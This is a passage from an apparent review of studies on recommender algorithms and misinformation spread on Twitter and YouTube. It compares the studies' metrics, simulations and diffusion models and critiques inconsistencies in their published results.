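Political leaning did predict quality in Angermaier and colleagues' data. Among the prominent accounts, the middle half of scores ranged from 87.5 to 100 for links to left-leaning outlets and from 20 to 69.5 for links to right-leaning outlets. The random users showed a similar divide. This matters for network-based recommendation because of homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. If people mostly follow their political allies, links to low-rated sites will be common in some parts of the network and rare in others, even though central and peripheral users share news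 of about equal quality.

Suggestions based on similarity would then give people in the affected neighbourhoods more of what they already have. Silva (2021), in *Instagram's suggestion algorithm is promoting accounts that share misinformation*, reported something like this for the advocacy group Media Matters. Users who showed an interest in anti-vaccine misinformation got suggestions that led them to more of it. Because the test started with interested users, it can't show how the feature affects everyone else.

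Homophily also interacts with clustering, the tendency of a person's contacts to be connected to each other. On the 12-user ring, three of the six pairs among each user's four neighbours are connected, so the clustering coefficient is 0.5. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) simulated 100 people who each held one of two opinions. At each step, a random person either copied a neighbour's opinion or swapped one connection for a new one with somebody who agreed with them. When the new contact could be anyone, frequent swapping split the network into two halves. When it had to be a friend of a friend, the network broke into many small groups, and many people were left with no connections. The groups typically had about 8 people if the network had been highly clustered at the start.

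In *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) found more mixed effects from recommending people with mutual contacts. Their model scores mutual contacts without considering opinion, whereas the friends of friends recommended in Veider and colleagues' work also had to agree with the user. Relying heavily on mutual contacts fragmented the network into more pieces than relying on similar opinions did, although a weaker reliance on similar opinions was enough to start breaking it up. But when recommendations depended mostly on similar opinions, giving a little weight to mutual contacts kept the network in one piece and favoured moderate views.

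Neither model includes false stories, but fragmentation would affect their spread in two opposite ways. People in a small, tight group see the same story from several contacts, which helps it spread if people need that reinforcement before sharing it. But the story can't leave a group that has no outside ties. With account suggestions, a false story could therefore reach almost everyone in some groups but fewer people overall.

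### Fewer spreaders suggested, more people near one

In *Do Recommender Systems Make Social Media More Susceptible to Misinformation Spreaders?*, Tommasel and Menczer (2022) tested account suggestions using 772 claims about COVID-19 that PolitiFact or Snopes had checked, and 112,433 matching tweets from 2020. They gave each tweet the verdict on its claim, which made 74% of the tweets fake. They counted a user as a spreader if more than half of the user's tweets were fake. They kept only users who had more than one tweet and belonged to the main connected network, which left 20,154 people with about five tweets each. They linked two users if one had replied to, mentioned, quoted or retweeted the other.

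The starting network consisted of the earliest 70% of interactions, and 41% of its users were spreaders. Six recommenders then suggested ten accounts to every user. The popularity recommender ranked accounts by their number of connections, and the friend-of-friend recommender did the same for accounts two steps away from the user. The others were resource allocation, matrix factorisation, random choice, and a content-based method that compared the wording of users' tweets.

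In the simulation that followed, a user picked at random accepted the next suggestion on their list and dropped their oldest connection. The model then applied the Q-voter rule, under which a user consults q neighbours. A non-spreader became a spreader only if all of those neighbours were spreaders, and a spreader stopped only if none of them were. Tommasel and Menczer ran the simulation until it settled and repeated it 50 times for each recommender.

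| Recommender | Spreaders among suggested accounts | Spreaders at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (users' actual later interactions) | 18.0% | 34.5% |
| Popularity | 16.4% | 36.6% |
| Friend-of-friend | 19.6% | 36.7% |
| Resource allocation | 16.4% | 36.8% |
| Matrix factorisation | 16.1% | 36.9% |
| Content-based | 37.1% | 20.0% |
| Random | 38.2% | 4.2% |

The networks whose recommenders suggested the most spreaders ended with the fewest. Random suggestions included spreaders roughly in proportion to their share of the population, but the new connections scattered them among non-spreaders. Under the random and content-based recommenders, more than half of the users became spreaders at some point, but most of them later stopped. The popularity-based and link-based recommenders suggested far fewer spreaders, but their networks ended with slightly more spreaders than the actual network.

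The popularity-based recommender also left 95% of users with at least one spreader among their contacts. It suggests nearly the same ten accounts to everyone, so a single spreader among the ten can end up in almost everyone's contacts. Most users can therefore have contact with a spreader even when spreaders make up a low percentage of the suggestions.

The Q-voter rule is responsible for much of this pattern. It requires agreement among neighbours, which puts the smaller side at a disadvantage in a well-mixed network. The article gives no value for q, but if it were 3, three random neighbours would all be spreaders 7% of the time and all be non-spreaders 21% of the time, so spreaders would quit much faster than they recruited. In the full data set, which includes the later interactions, 80% of users counted as spreaders. If the simulation had started from there, random suggestions would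 probably have turned almost everyone into a spreader. Tommasel and Menczer similarly note that with the groups reversed, the same recommenders would have helped the non-spreaders. Their result is better evidence that clustered ties protect a minority view than that they favour misinformation.

The published numbers also have problems. In five of the seven columns of the article's first results table, including the share of spreaders, popularity and resource allocation have identical averages and standard deviations. They differ in the two accuracy columns, so they can't have produced the same lists, and the most likely explanation is a copying error. The shared figures look wrong for popularity. If everyone gets nearly the same accounts, the share of spreaders should hardly vary from user to user, but its standard deviation is 0.22, larger than the average. For friend-of-friend, which also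 ranks by popularity, it is 0.022. The 16.4% probably belongs to resource allocation, in which case the figure for popularity is unknown. The main contrast still holds, because Tommasel and Menczer say that the most popular accounts were mostly non-spreaders, and the two recommenders have different results in the simulation table. The publisher's page for *Do Recommender Systems Make Social Media More Susceptible to Misinformation Spreaders?* lists no correction.

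The text is also inconsistent with the second table. According to the text, only friend-of-friend suggestions increased the separation between spreaders and non-spreaders. In the table, the separation score is 0.193 for the actual network, 0.340 for popularity, 0.363 for friend-of-friend and 0.445 for resource allocation. By these scores, all the popularity-based and link-based suggestions increased separation, and resource allocation increased it more than friend-of-friend did.

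### Which recommenders build disinformation networks?

Muñoz, Barba-Rojas and colleagues reached a different ranking in *The Role of Recommendation Algorithms in the Formation of Disinformation Networks*. They used posts from 275 accounts that fact-checking sites had linked to disinformation and 275 accounts of journalists, all from Spanish-speaking Twitter between 2019 and August 2022. For each week, 12 algorithms recommended ten posts to every user, based on whom the user had retweeted before. Simulated users then retweeted some of the posts, with those near the top more likely to be chosen, and each of these retweets became a link in a new network.

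Two of the algorithms relied mainly on links between users. "Friendship" used Adamic and Adar's measure of similarity between users, and PropFlow used the probability that a random walk from one user would reach another. Muñoz and colleagues judged two others the most dangerous: DeepRank, a neural network that combines text with connections, and Word2Vec, which matches posts by their wording. They based this mainly on the structure of the networks among disinformation accounts, reasoning that disinformation travels quickly through dense, cohesive networks with short paths.

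| Algorithm | Efficiency (higher means shorter paths) | Clustering | Average retweets of recommended users | Links from journalists to disinformation accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.059 | 0.017 | 41.5 | 3,225 |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.061 | 0.021 | 44.8 | 2,515 |
| DeepRank | 0.055 | 0.024 | 38.3 | 2,376 |
| Word2Vec | 0.047 | 0.020 | 38.3 | 3,211 |
| Friendship | 0.030 | 0.007 | 41.2 | 3,219 |
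| PropFlow | 0.020 | 0.007 | 49.8 | 3,232 |

The link-based algorithms' networks had longer paths and much less clustering than DeepRank's or Word2Vec's, so these algorithms look fairly harmless by the first two measures. But short paths can't be a sign of a dangerous recommender, because choosing posts at random produces them too. Random recommendation ranked second of all 12 algorithms on efficiency, ahead of both DeepRank and Word2Vec. Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to links between people who would never connect in reality.

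The other two measures gave the opposite result. Muñoz and colleagues measure amplification by how much the users an algorithm recommends are retweeted. PropFlow scored highest of all 12 algorithms on this measure, while DeepRank and Word2Vec scored below random. PropFlow also created the most links from journalists to disinformation accounts, though only seven more than random. DeepRank created the second fewest.

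It is also surprising that link-based recommendation produced so little clustering in Muñoz and colleagues' simulation, since resource allocation had doubled the clustering coefficient in Tommasel and Menczer's, from 0.033 to 0.069. Tommasel and Menczer's links were lasting contacts, and the recommender kept adding people from the same circles, whereas Muñoz and colleagues' links were retweets, which formed a new network each week.

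Which of these measures matters more depends on how people decide to share. If they need to see a story from several contacts, a tight network like DeepRank's is the greater concern. If one exposure is enough, links to outsiders such as journalists matter more, and PropFlow did worse than DeepRank on that measure. Muñoz and colleagues measured the networks' shape and the retweets within them, but did not follow individual stories from person to person.

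## How much misleading content do different recommenders put in their lists?

The most direct way to compare recommenders is to have each one make a list for every user and count the misleading items. Researchers can do this with stored data, without a live platform, and can try many algorithms on the same users. But the results depend heavily on how they prepare the data. In one study, a most-popular recommender filled every top-five list with false items in one version of the data and recommended virtually none in another, although both versions came from the same users.

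### The offline list test

An offline list test starts with a log of who shared what and a label for whether each item is misleading. Researchers train a recommender on the log, generate the top N items for each user, usually leaving out what the user has already shared, and count the misleading ones. Many also hold back some interactions to check whether the recommender can predict them. Fernández and colleagues skipped that check to use all their data, so their test measured how misleading the lists were but not whether users would have wanted the recommended items.

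They proposed three measures, two of which later studies have adopted. The misinformation count (MC) is the misleading share of a user's list:

MC@N = (misleading items in the top N) / N

The misinformation ratio difference (MRD) compares the list with the user's history:

MRD@N = m_t − m_r

m_t is the misleading share of the user's history, and m_r is the misleading share of the list. Researchers average both measures over all users. A positive MRD means the lists have a smaller misleading share than the histories. Some papers subtract the other way round, so that a positive value means a larger share, and it helps to check which order a paper uses before comparing results.

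On the invented news site, Ana's history contained no false articles, but one-third of her most-popular list was false. Her MC@3 is 0.33 and her MRD@3 is 0 − 0.33 = −0.33. Half of Eve's history was false, but her list contained no false articles, so her MC@3 is 0 and her MRD@3 is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Their average MRD@3 is +0.08. By this measure, the recommender slightly reduces misleading content, even though it showed Ana her first false article.

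The third measure, the misinformation Gini (MG), describes how evenly the recommendations are spread over the false items. Fernández and colleagues define it only in words. They count how often each false item appears in anyone's list and add one extra entry for all the neutral items together. The usual formula for diversity in recommendation fits their description:

MG = 1 − Σ (2k − n − 1)·p_k / (n − 1)

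In this formula, n is the number of entries, p_k is the share of all recommendations that entry k receives, and k runs from the least to the most recommended entry. Unlike an ordinary Gini coefficient, which is high when a few entries take most of the total, MG is high when the recommendations are evenly spread. If everybody gets the same ten false items and nothing else, MG equals 9/(n − 1). With about 760 false items in the data, that is 0.012, the value Fernández and colleagues report for top-ten lists from the most-popular recommender.

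MG is hard to interpret without MC. A recommender gets a low MG if it shows everyone the same few falsehoods, but also if it shows hardly any falsehoods, because the neutral entry then accounts for nearly all the recommendations.

### Opposite results from the same users

Fernández and colleagues built their data from 476 tweets about COVID-19 that fact-checkers had labelled false. They took the users who had posted these tweets and up to 20 users who had retweeted each one, downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets per account, and searched them for 59,525 known false claims. They classed everything that matched no known false claim as "neutral", including any falsehoods that fact-checkers had missed. They then kept only English items and dropped neutral items without links. The final data contained 2,921 users, 1,014,004 items and 1,116,658 shares, and every user had shared between 1 and 15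 false items.

False items were so rare in these data that the researchers also made three versions of the dataset with a fixed ratio of false items in each user's history. To reach a ratio of 0.2, for example, they would reduce a history of 3 false items and 400 neutral ones to all 3 false items and 12 randomly chosen neutral ones. This step removed 97% of all shares, nearly all of them neutral.

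The table gives the average MC for each recommender, with the length of the list in the column heading.

| Recommender | Unaltered data, top 5 | Unaltered data, top 20 | Ratio 0.2, top 5 | Ratio 0.5, top 5 | Ratio 0.8, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.133 | 0.759 |
| Most popular | 0.000 | 0.098 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
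| Item-based | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.091 | 0.132 | 0.667 |
| User-based | 0.068 | 0.044 | 0.327 | 0.340 | 0.897 |

At a ratio of 0.2, almost all the items recommended by the most-popular recommender and matrix factorisation were false, compared with about one in eleven for the item-based recommender. MG was 0.006 for the most-popular recommender, which gave everybody the same few false items, and 0.189 for matrix factorisation, which gave different false items to different people. The item-based recommender also had a low MG, 0.005, but this was because its lists were mostly neutral.

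In the unaltered data, the most-popular recommender had the smallest share of false items of the five recommenders in lists of five, but the largest in lists of 20, at 9.8%. Fernández and colleagues explain the first result by saying that false items were no longer common enough to rank near the top. That explanation works for lists of five or ten, but about two of the 20 most-shared items must have been false, even though false items made up less than 0.1% of all items.

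The fixed ratios are also inexact. At 0.2, the most-popular lists were entirely false and their MRD was −0.864, so the average history must have been 13.6% false. The same calculation gives 98.5% for the 0.8 version, in which users had fewer than two items each on average. A user with only one false item can't have a history that is 80% false, and the procedure seems to have left most such users with only that item. Recommendations based on histories this short are weak evidence of how a recommender treats people who share a lot of misinformation.

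These figures come from the 2021 preprint. Miriam Fernández presented a later version, *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Spread of Misinformation*, at the 2024 ACM Web Science Conference, according to KMi (2024), an institute at the Open University.

### Popular by construction

In the 0.5 version, random lists were about 13% false, which implies that roughly 760 of the 5,761 items were false. These items received half of the 10,084 shares, or about 6.6 each on average. The other half went to the 5,000 or so neutral items, which averaged about 1.01 each. Because almost no neutral item had more than one share, a most-popular recommender could hardly avoid the false ones.

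Part of this gap comes from the resampling. At a ratio of 0.2, a neutral item kept only about 3% of its shares. If 100 users had shared an ordinary news story, two or three shares would survive on average, whereas a false claim with 20 shares would normally keep all 20. Resampling would therefore move the ordinary story from far ahead of the false claim to far behind it. Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be obvious once every user has to have at least 20% misinformation, but they consider it realistic because false news often becomes popular quickly.

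The way they chose users had a similar effect, even before the resampling. They chose people who had retweeted particular false tweets, up to 20 people per tweet. A false tweet could therefore enter the data with 20 shares, while a neutral item had more than one share only if several of these people happened to post it. Even the 9.8% figure from the unaltered data is less reliable as a result, since a sample of ordinary Twitter users would probably contain fewer shares of those false tweets.

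A third possible cause is how posts were merged into items. Fernández and colleagues treated tweets with the same text, link or original tweet as one item. For false claims, they could also use fact-checkers' databases, which group several links and wordings under one claim. No such database exists for ordinary news, so two outlets' reports of the same storm would probably remain two items with separate share counts.

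The effect of merging is easier to see in a master's thesis by de Paz García (2021), *El impacto de los sistemas de recomendación en la propagación*, supervised by a co-author of the Twitter study. The thesis uses tweets linked to 852 PolitiFact fact-checks from January 2020 to February 2021. It counts a tweet as misleading if somebody replied to it with a link to a fact-check, and as good if the tweet itself contained such a link. This rule is rough, since people can also reply with a fact-check to a joke or an accurate tweet. The thesis merges all misleading tweets about a claim into one item and all good tweets about it into another, but keeps each neutral tweet from the same users' timelines as a separate item.

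De Paz García first tested recommenders on data without neutral tweets, varying the share of misleading ones. The most-popular recommender's lists followed that share closely, with 1 misleading item in ten when the share was 10%, 3.9 at 30%, 6.8 at 60% and 10 at 90%. No other recommender in the test listed fewer misleading items at 10%, but all the others listed at least slightly fewer at 90%.

The next step was to add neutral tweets, about 230,000 in one setting. When 90% of the fact-checked tweets were misleading, all ten items in the most-popular lists were still misleading. With twice as many neutral tweets, nine were. Random lists fell from 7.1 misleading items to 1.0, and lists from a neural-network recommender fell from 9.7 to 2.2. (The averages seem to leave out users who received no misleading items, so the true figure for random lists would be lower.) The neutral tweets made little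 difference to the most-popular lists because each had only one share. The same video of a football goal posted by 500 users would have counted as 500 items with one share each, while a false claim posted by 500 users would have counted as one item with 500 shares.

Real platforms rank posts, and a plain most-popular recommender does not detect when two differently worded posts make the same claim. A fairer test would either merge tweets about ordinary events in the same way or leave all tweets unmerged. Without such a test, a most-popular list full of false claims is weak evidence that popularity ranking favours falsehood, because merging the tweets had already made the false claims popular in the data.

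### Neighbours, factors and the pull towards popularity

A user-based recommender that gave everyone an equal vote would be counting shares, so a larger neighbourhood should make its lists more like the most-popular list. Consistent with this, Fernández and colleagues report that, at a ratio of 0.2, 4.8% of top-ten recommendations were false with 10 neighbours, 21.3% with 50 and 24.2% with 100. Giving extra weight to the closest neighbours cut the figure from 24.2% to 5.2%. The item-based recommender stayed between 12% and 14% at every neighbourhood size.

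The researchers conclude that small neighbourhoods limit misinformation under all the conditions they tested, including the unaltered data, where the false share rose from 3.8% with 10 neighbours to 5.7% with 100. Popularity can't explain that rise, because the most-popular top ten in the unaltered data was only 0.2% false, so moving towards it should have lowered the false share. A more likely explanation is that false claims were often the only thing two users had in common. Neutral items averaged barely more than one share each, and the researchers had recruited people through the false tweets they retweeted. Adding neighbours would then tend to add people who had shared false claims.

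Popularity explains why using fewer factors in matrix factorisation had opposite effects before and after resampling. Using 20 factors instead of 100 reduced the false share of top-ten lists from 7.7% to 1.5% in the unaltered data, but raised it from 90.7% to 99.7% at a ratio of 0.2. Fernández and colleagues call this inconsistent, but a model with few factors stays close to the most-popular list, as the single-factor version did in the toy example, and that list was clean in the unaltered data and entirely false after resampling.

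De Paz García found no consistent effect of neighbourhood size. With 10% misleading content, the user-based recommender did best with 50 neighbours and slightly worse with 100. With 60% or 90%, it did worst with 50 and best with 100. The neighbour-based recommenders also had trouble finding neighbours, because half or more of the users had only one fact-checked tweet. The user-based one could make recommendations for 54% of users when 10% of the content was misleading, and for 31% when 90% was. A low count of misleading items is less impressive if most users get no list, and none of these results would justify choosing a platform's neighbourhood size to reduce misinformation.

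### What happens when users accept the recommendations

On a platform, recommendations become part of the data used to train later ones, but a single list test treats the log as fixed. Fernández and colleagues simulated one further round at a ratio of 0.2. They assumed that every user accepted the first three items on the list, then retrained the recommenders and counted the false items in the new top ten.

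| Recommender used in the first round | False share from matrix factorisation in the second round | False share from the user-based recommender in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 98.8% | 76.2% |
| User-based | 65.8% | 35.5% |

In the first round, 98.4% of the items recommended by matrix factorisation were false, compared with 21.3% for the user-based recommender. Repeated use of the user-based recommender raised its share of false items by two-thirds. The share was also much higher when the user-based recommender followed a round of matrix factorisation, because it then learned from histories that matrix factorisation had filled with false items. A platform that replaced its recommender might not see the full benefit until its users had built up newer histories.

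Real users don't accept everything at the top of a list, so these increases are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The false items' popularity is also inflated at this ratio, and the simulation carries that inflation over. The contrast between the two rows depends less on this inflation, because any recommender that learns from past sharing will also learn from the sharing that earlier recommendations caused.

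### A different result on YouTube

Hornig, Pera and Scholtes (2024), in *Misinformation in video recommendations*, compared a wider range of algorithms on 15,070 YouTube videos. They kept the original mix of videos, in which 1.3% promoted misinformation, 2.6% debunked it and 96% were neutral. The videos came from an earlier YouTube audit of conspiracy theories about the 9/11 attacks, the moon landing, chemtrails, the flat earth and vaccines.

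Because some videos argue against misinformation, Hornig and colleagues scored each promoting video +1, each debunking video −1 and each neutral one 0. The normalised score (NS) is the average over the list. The second score, SERP-MS, gives more weight to videos near the top:

SERP-MS = Σ x_r·(n − r + 1) / (n(n + 1)/2)

where x_r is the score of the video at rank r and n is the length of the list. SERP stands for "search engine results page". Suppose a list of ten has promoting videos at ranks 2, 3 and 9 and debunking ones at ranks 1, 5 and 6. Its NS is 0, the same as for ten neutral videos. Its SERP-MS is (9 + 8 + 2 − 10 − 6 − 5)/55, or −0.04, because the debunking videos are placed slightly higher.

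No recommender had a positive average on either score. The best were the item-based recommender and deep matrix factorisation, which uses a neural network. Both scored below −0.15, so their lists of ten averaged over one and a half more debunking videos than promoting ones. The user-based recommender also did well. Recommending the most popular videos gave significantly better scores than ordinary matrix factorisation and one of its neural variants. Those two scored no lower than −0.05, as did random recommendation.

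Both scores improve when a recommender adds debunking videos, so a list with two promoting and four debunking videos scores better than a list with neither. The result therefore doesn't show that popular lists had fewer promoting videos. Four debunking videos may well be useful to somebody who already believes that the earth is flat, but the list with neither is probably better for somebody who has never thought about it.

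The viewers in these data were automated accounts from the earlier audit, which clicked on the first video that YouTube recommended. "Most popular" therefore means most often watched by these accounts, and Hornig and colleagues note that these were not the most-watched videos on YouTube. The accounts also seem to have been very predictable. On a measure of ranking accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, four recommenders, including the item-based and user-based ones, scored above 0.9, while most of the others scored below 0.2. A recommender that predicts such accounts well will reproduce the mix of videos they watched, so its low misinformation score may reflect the audit's design more than the algorithm. Unlike MRD, neither NS nor SERP-MS compares a list with the viewer's history.

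The labels add further uncertainty. A classifier assigned 83% of them, and it was right about 83% of the time in testing. Only about 200 videos in the collection are labeled "promoting", so if the classifier mislabeled even 1% of the neutral videos as "promoting", more than half of those 200 labels would be wrong.

The YouTube results make it hard to rank algorithms from the Twitter study alone. User-based recommendation had the most misleading top-five lists in the unaltered Twitter data but was among the better methods on YouTube. Ordinary matrix factorisation did worse than the most-popular list both on YouTube and in the unaltered Twitter top five. Pathak and colleagues also found more false stories in collaborative filtering's lists than in most-popular ones. In all three comparisons, the most-popular recommender looked better than it did after Fernández and colleagues resampled their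 users' histories.

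## How far does misleading content spread after it is recommended?

A false story recommended to ten users may stop there, or they may share it with followers who share it again, so counting the misleading items in a list doesn't measure how far they spread. Pathak and colleagues simulated this spread on Twitter, starting from the lists of seven recommenders. The popularity-based and network-based recommenders listed less misinformation than collaborative filtering did, but each false story they listed reached far more people. Much of that difference arose before any follower shared anything, because these two recommenders put the same story in so many users' lists.

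### From a list to a cascade

Both datasets record which Twitter users shared which articles and who follows whom. Pathak and colleagues kept only users who had shared at least eight of the articles, so that the recommenders had enough history. In the PolitiFact data, this reduced the number of users from 295,469 to 1,028, so the simulated network contains only unusually active news sharers.

| | PolitiFact data | Health data |
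|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,028 | 5,406 |
| Articles | 542 (322 fake) | 1,690 (472 fake) |
| Shares | 20,265 (56% of them of fake articles) | 120,124 (25% of them of fake articles) |
| Follow links between users | 3,021 | 4,102 |

The health network has fewer links than users, so at least 1,304 of its 5,406 users follow nobody else in the data. Stories can't reach these users through the network's follow links.

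Two of the seven recommenders were baselines, random and most-popular. Three used collaborative filtering: user-based, item-based and matrix factorisation with 40 factors. Of the other two, one was content-based and one was network-based, using Jamali and Ester's trust-based factorisation with ten factors.

In the first experiment, Pathak and colleagues held back the latest article each user had shared, trained the recommenders on the rest and had each one list ten articles per user. They measured the proportion of misleading articles in the lists (MC) and how it differed from the proportion in the users' histories (MRD). They also measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which scores each list 1 if the held-back article comes first, 1/2 if second and so on, then averages the scores.

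The second experiment started from those lists. For each false story, the researchers assumed that every user who had it in their top ten shared it, and called these the seed users. A diffusion model then simulated the story's spread from follower to follower until nobody new shared it. The researchers ran each model 100 times and averaged the percentage of users who had shared the story by the end. This average, the expected spread, includes the seed users.

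They used three diffusion models. Suppose Hana follows four accounts and two of them have shared a story.

- In the independent cascade model, each account that shares the story gets one chance to pass it to each follower. The probability is usually 1 divided by the number of accounts the follower follows, so here it is 25%. The chance that at least one of the two accounts succeeds is 1 − 0.75², or 44%.
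- In the linear threshold model, Hana has a threshold between 0 and 1, usually a random one. She shares the story once the proportion of her followed accounts that have shared it reaches her threshold. The proportion is 0.5, so she has a 50% chance of sharing.
- The node profile threshold model adds a check to the linear threshold model. If Hana reaches her threshold, the model draws a random number between 0 and 1, and she shares the story only if the number is at least as high as her "profile". The profile measures how closely the article she shared last resembles those she shared before. With a profile of 0.3, her overall chance is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. In every round, a small proportion of users, set at 0.001, also start sharing the story spontaneously.

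The profile is supposed to reflect people's tendency to share the kinds of things they have shared before. But as Pathak and colleagues describe the check, a higher profile value makes Hana less likely to share.

### Fewer false stories listed, more people reached

In the first experiment, all three collaborative filtering methods had significantly higher MC than the most-popular, content-based and trust-based recommenders on both datasets. The collaborative filtering lists were about as misleading as the users' own histories. These methods also predicted the held-back share well, and only the most-popular recommender on the PolitiFact data did comparably well. The content-based and trust-based recommenders looked safest when judged by MC alone.

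The table shows the average expected spread of a false story in the second experiment.

| Recommender | PolitiFact, linear threshold | PolitiFact, independent cascade | PolitiFact, node profile | Health, linear threshold | Health, independent cascade | Health, node profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 52.36% | 73.31% | 69.78% | 28.04% | 46.03% | 54.51% |
| Trust-based | 36.02% | 64.34% | 60.53% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
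| Matrix factorisation | 14.94% | 56.34% | 51.27% | 1.87% | 40.83% | 38.14% |
| User-based | 13.86% | 54.57% | 51.62% | 1.82% | 41.59% | 38.20% |
| Item-based | 11.97% | 52.44% | 50.89% | 1.84% | 38.35% | 38.18% |
| Content-based | 7.25% | 48.02% | 50.29% | 1.66% | 36.73% | 38.12% |

Of the six recommenders, the most-popular and trust-based ones had the highest spread in every column, and the content-based one had the lowest. On the PolitiFact data, the most-popular recommender led the content-based one by 45 percentage points under the linear threshold model, but by 25 under the independent cascade model and 19 under the node profile model.

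Pathak and colleagues nevertheless recommend trust-based factorisation, along with the content-based method, to anyone whose priority is reducing the impact of misinformation. This advice is consistent with the results for the recommendation lists but conflicts with the results for spread.

### How much of the spread is the recommendation itself?

A story recommended to 400 users already has 400 sharers when the diffusion model starts. Pathak and colleagues report the number of these initial sharers, called seeds, for the two recommenders with the highest spread. The table subtracts the seeds from the spread for the linear threshold model.

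| Data and recommender | Seed users | Seeds as a share of all users | Expected spread | Spread beyond the seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, most popular | 417 | 40.6% | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| PolitiFact, trust-based | 188 | 18.3% | 36.0% | 17.7% |
| Health, most popular | 1,437 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 1.5% |
| Health, trust-based | 5,256 | 97.2% | 99% | 1.8% |

On the health data, almost all of the spread came directly from the recommendations. The trust-based recommender recommended each false story to 97% of users, and the simulation counted all of them as having shared it. On the PolitiFact data, users who were recommended a story made up 77% of its spread under the most-popular recommender and about half under the trust-based recommender.

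On the PolitiFact data, the trust-based recommender's stories spread further beyond the seeds mainly because more users were left to reach. Under the linear threshold model, a story reached 20% of the remaining users with the most-popular recommender and 22% with the trust-based one. Under the independent cascade model, the figures were 55% and 56%. For the collaborative filtering and content-based recommenders, the independent cascade figure must lie between 44% and 56%, since their seeds can't outnumber everyone their stories reached under the linear threshold model. A story therefore reached about half of the remaining users under the independent cascade model, whichever recommender had started it.

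These calculations assume that the seed counts are averages per story, although the article is ambiguous. Pathak and colleagues define seeds separately for each story and label the chart of seed counts as an average, but they also write that the most-popular recommender showed "at least one fake news item" to 417 users. The 417 can't be a count of users who were shown any fake story, unless the researchers traced no more than about ten different fake stories. Because 59% of the PolitiFact articles are fake, a random list of ten would contain at least one fake article for practically all 1,028 users. The random recommender would then have the most seeds, but Pathak and colleagues report fewer for it than for the most-popular and trust-based recommenders.

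The averages also seem to leave out false stories that a recommender never listed, although the paper describes them as covering every fake article in the test set. On the health data, each user got ten recommendations, so the trust-based recommender could have shown at most ten stories to 5,256 users each. The test set contained 5,406 shares. If they resembled the rest of the data, about a quarter were of fake articles, and these must have included more than ten different articles.

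A recommender that lists less misinformation can still have a higher expected spread if it shows the same few false stories to many users. Suppose 100 users get ten recommendations each. A recommender that gives everybody the same list, with two false stories in it, makes 200 false recommendations, and each false story has 100 seeds (initial sharers). A personalised recommender that makes 500 false recommendations, two and a half times as many, but spreads them evenly over 100 stories gives each story only five seeds.

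Something similar probably happened on the PolitiFact data. Pathak and colleagues report that the most-popular recommender presented 3.42% of the misinformation items in that data and 1.5% in the health data, which would be 11 of the 322 fake articles and 7 of the 472. With 417 seeds each, the 11 PolitiFact articles would make the lists about 45% false. That is less than the 59% expected of random lists, which agrees with the first experiment.

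Comparing total reach gives a different picture from comparing reach per story. Under the independent cascade model, the most-popular recommender's 11 false stories each reach 73% of users, which adds up to about 8,300 shares. Matrix factorisation must have recommended at least 37 false stories if 56% of its recommendations were false, like the users' histories, and each story had at most 154 seeds. With each story reaching 56% of users, that adds up to more than 21,000 shares. Under the linear threshold model, the totals might be about equal. These rough estimates suggest that the most-popular recommender makes a few false stories very widespread but need not increase the total. That concentration is more dangerous when the aim is to stop a single rumour during an election than when it is to limit how many false claims people see overall.

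*Analyzing the Interplay between Diversity of News Recommendations and Misinformation Spread* (Pathak and Spezzano, 2024) examines this question using two Twitter datasets. Popularity-based and network-based recommenders produced less diverse top-ten lists than collaborative and content-based ones, and more misinformation spread from those lists. Pathak and Spezzano conclude that greater diversity reduces spread. Based on the seed counts, the reduction seems to depend more specifically on different users getting different stories. If a recommender gave everyone the same ten articles on ten unrelated topics, each list would be diverse, but every user would still be a seed for every story.

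### Was the trust-based result really about social ties?

Pathak and colleagues attribute the trust-based recommender's high spread to its tendency to give connected users the same stories, which creates more seeds. This may partly explain the PolitiFact result, but it fits the health result poorly, because there were too few follow links for social ties to have made 97% of users' lists alike.

The researchers note that the trust-based recommender was suggesting the most popular articles in the health data, possibly because of its formula. The error term covers only ratings that exist, and in sharing data those are all 1s, so the model has no examples of users disliking an article. Each share adds a term that pulls an article's predicted ratings up towards 1, while the penalty on large factors holds down the predictions for articles with few shares. If the researchers trained the model on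 recorded shares alone, it would therefore rank articles roughly by popularity. The 99% spread would then in effect be evidence about popularity-based recommendation.

Oddly, the recommender that explicitly ranks by popularity had only 1,437 seeds per story on the same data. This may be because it left out articles that users had already shared, while the trust-based recommender did not. The paper does not explain the difference.

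The diffusion models also do not predict more spread when a recommender reaches people who are connected to each other. In the ring example, seeding two neighbours beat seeding two distant users only if a second exposure more than tripled the chance of sharing. The usual settings raise that chance by less than that. For someone who follows four accounts, it goes from 25% to 50% in the linear threshold model and from 25% to 44% in the independent cascade model. Comparing the simulation with one started from 188 randomly chosen users could show whether the position of the trust-based seeds mattered.

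### Problems with the diffusion models

The differences between the diffusion models are harder to explain than the differences between the recommenders. With the usual settings, the independent cascade model can't produce a larger expected spread than the linear threshold model from the same seeds. If k of the d accounts a user follows have shared a story, the linear threshold model gives the user a k/d chance of sharing it. The independent cascade model gives a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/d)^k, which is never higher than k/d.

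In a cascade, each route from a seed to a user has a probability, which is the product of 1/d for each person along the way. Under the linear threshold model, the chance that the story reaches the user equals the sum of these probabilities over all routes. Under the independent cascade model, the sum is only an upper limit, because several routes can succeed at once.

Yet the independent cascade results are higher for every recommender below the 99% ceiling. For content-based recommendation on the health data, the result is 36.73% with independent cascade and 1.66% with the other model. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to each followed account giving a user another independent chance to share. With the usual settings, though, those extra chances can't account for the difference. They describe these settings as usual but don't say whether they used them, so at least one model probably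 ran with other values or stopped early.

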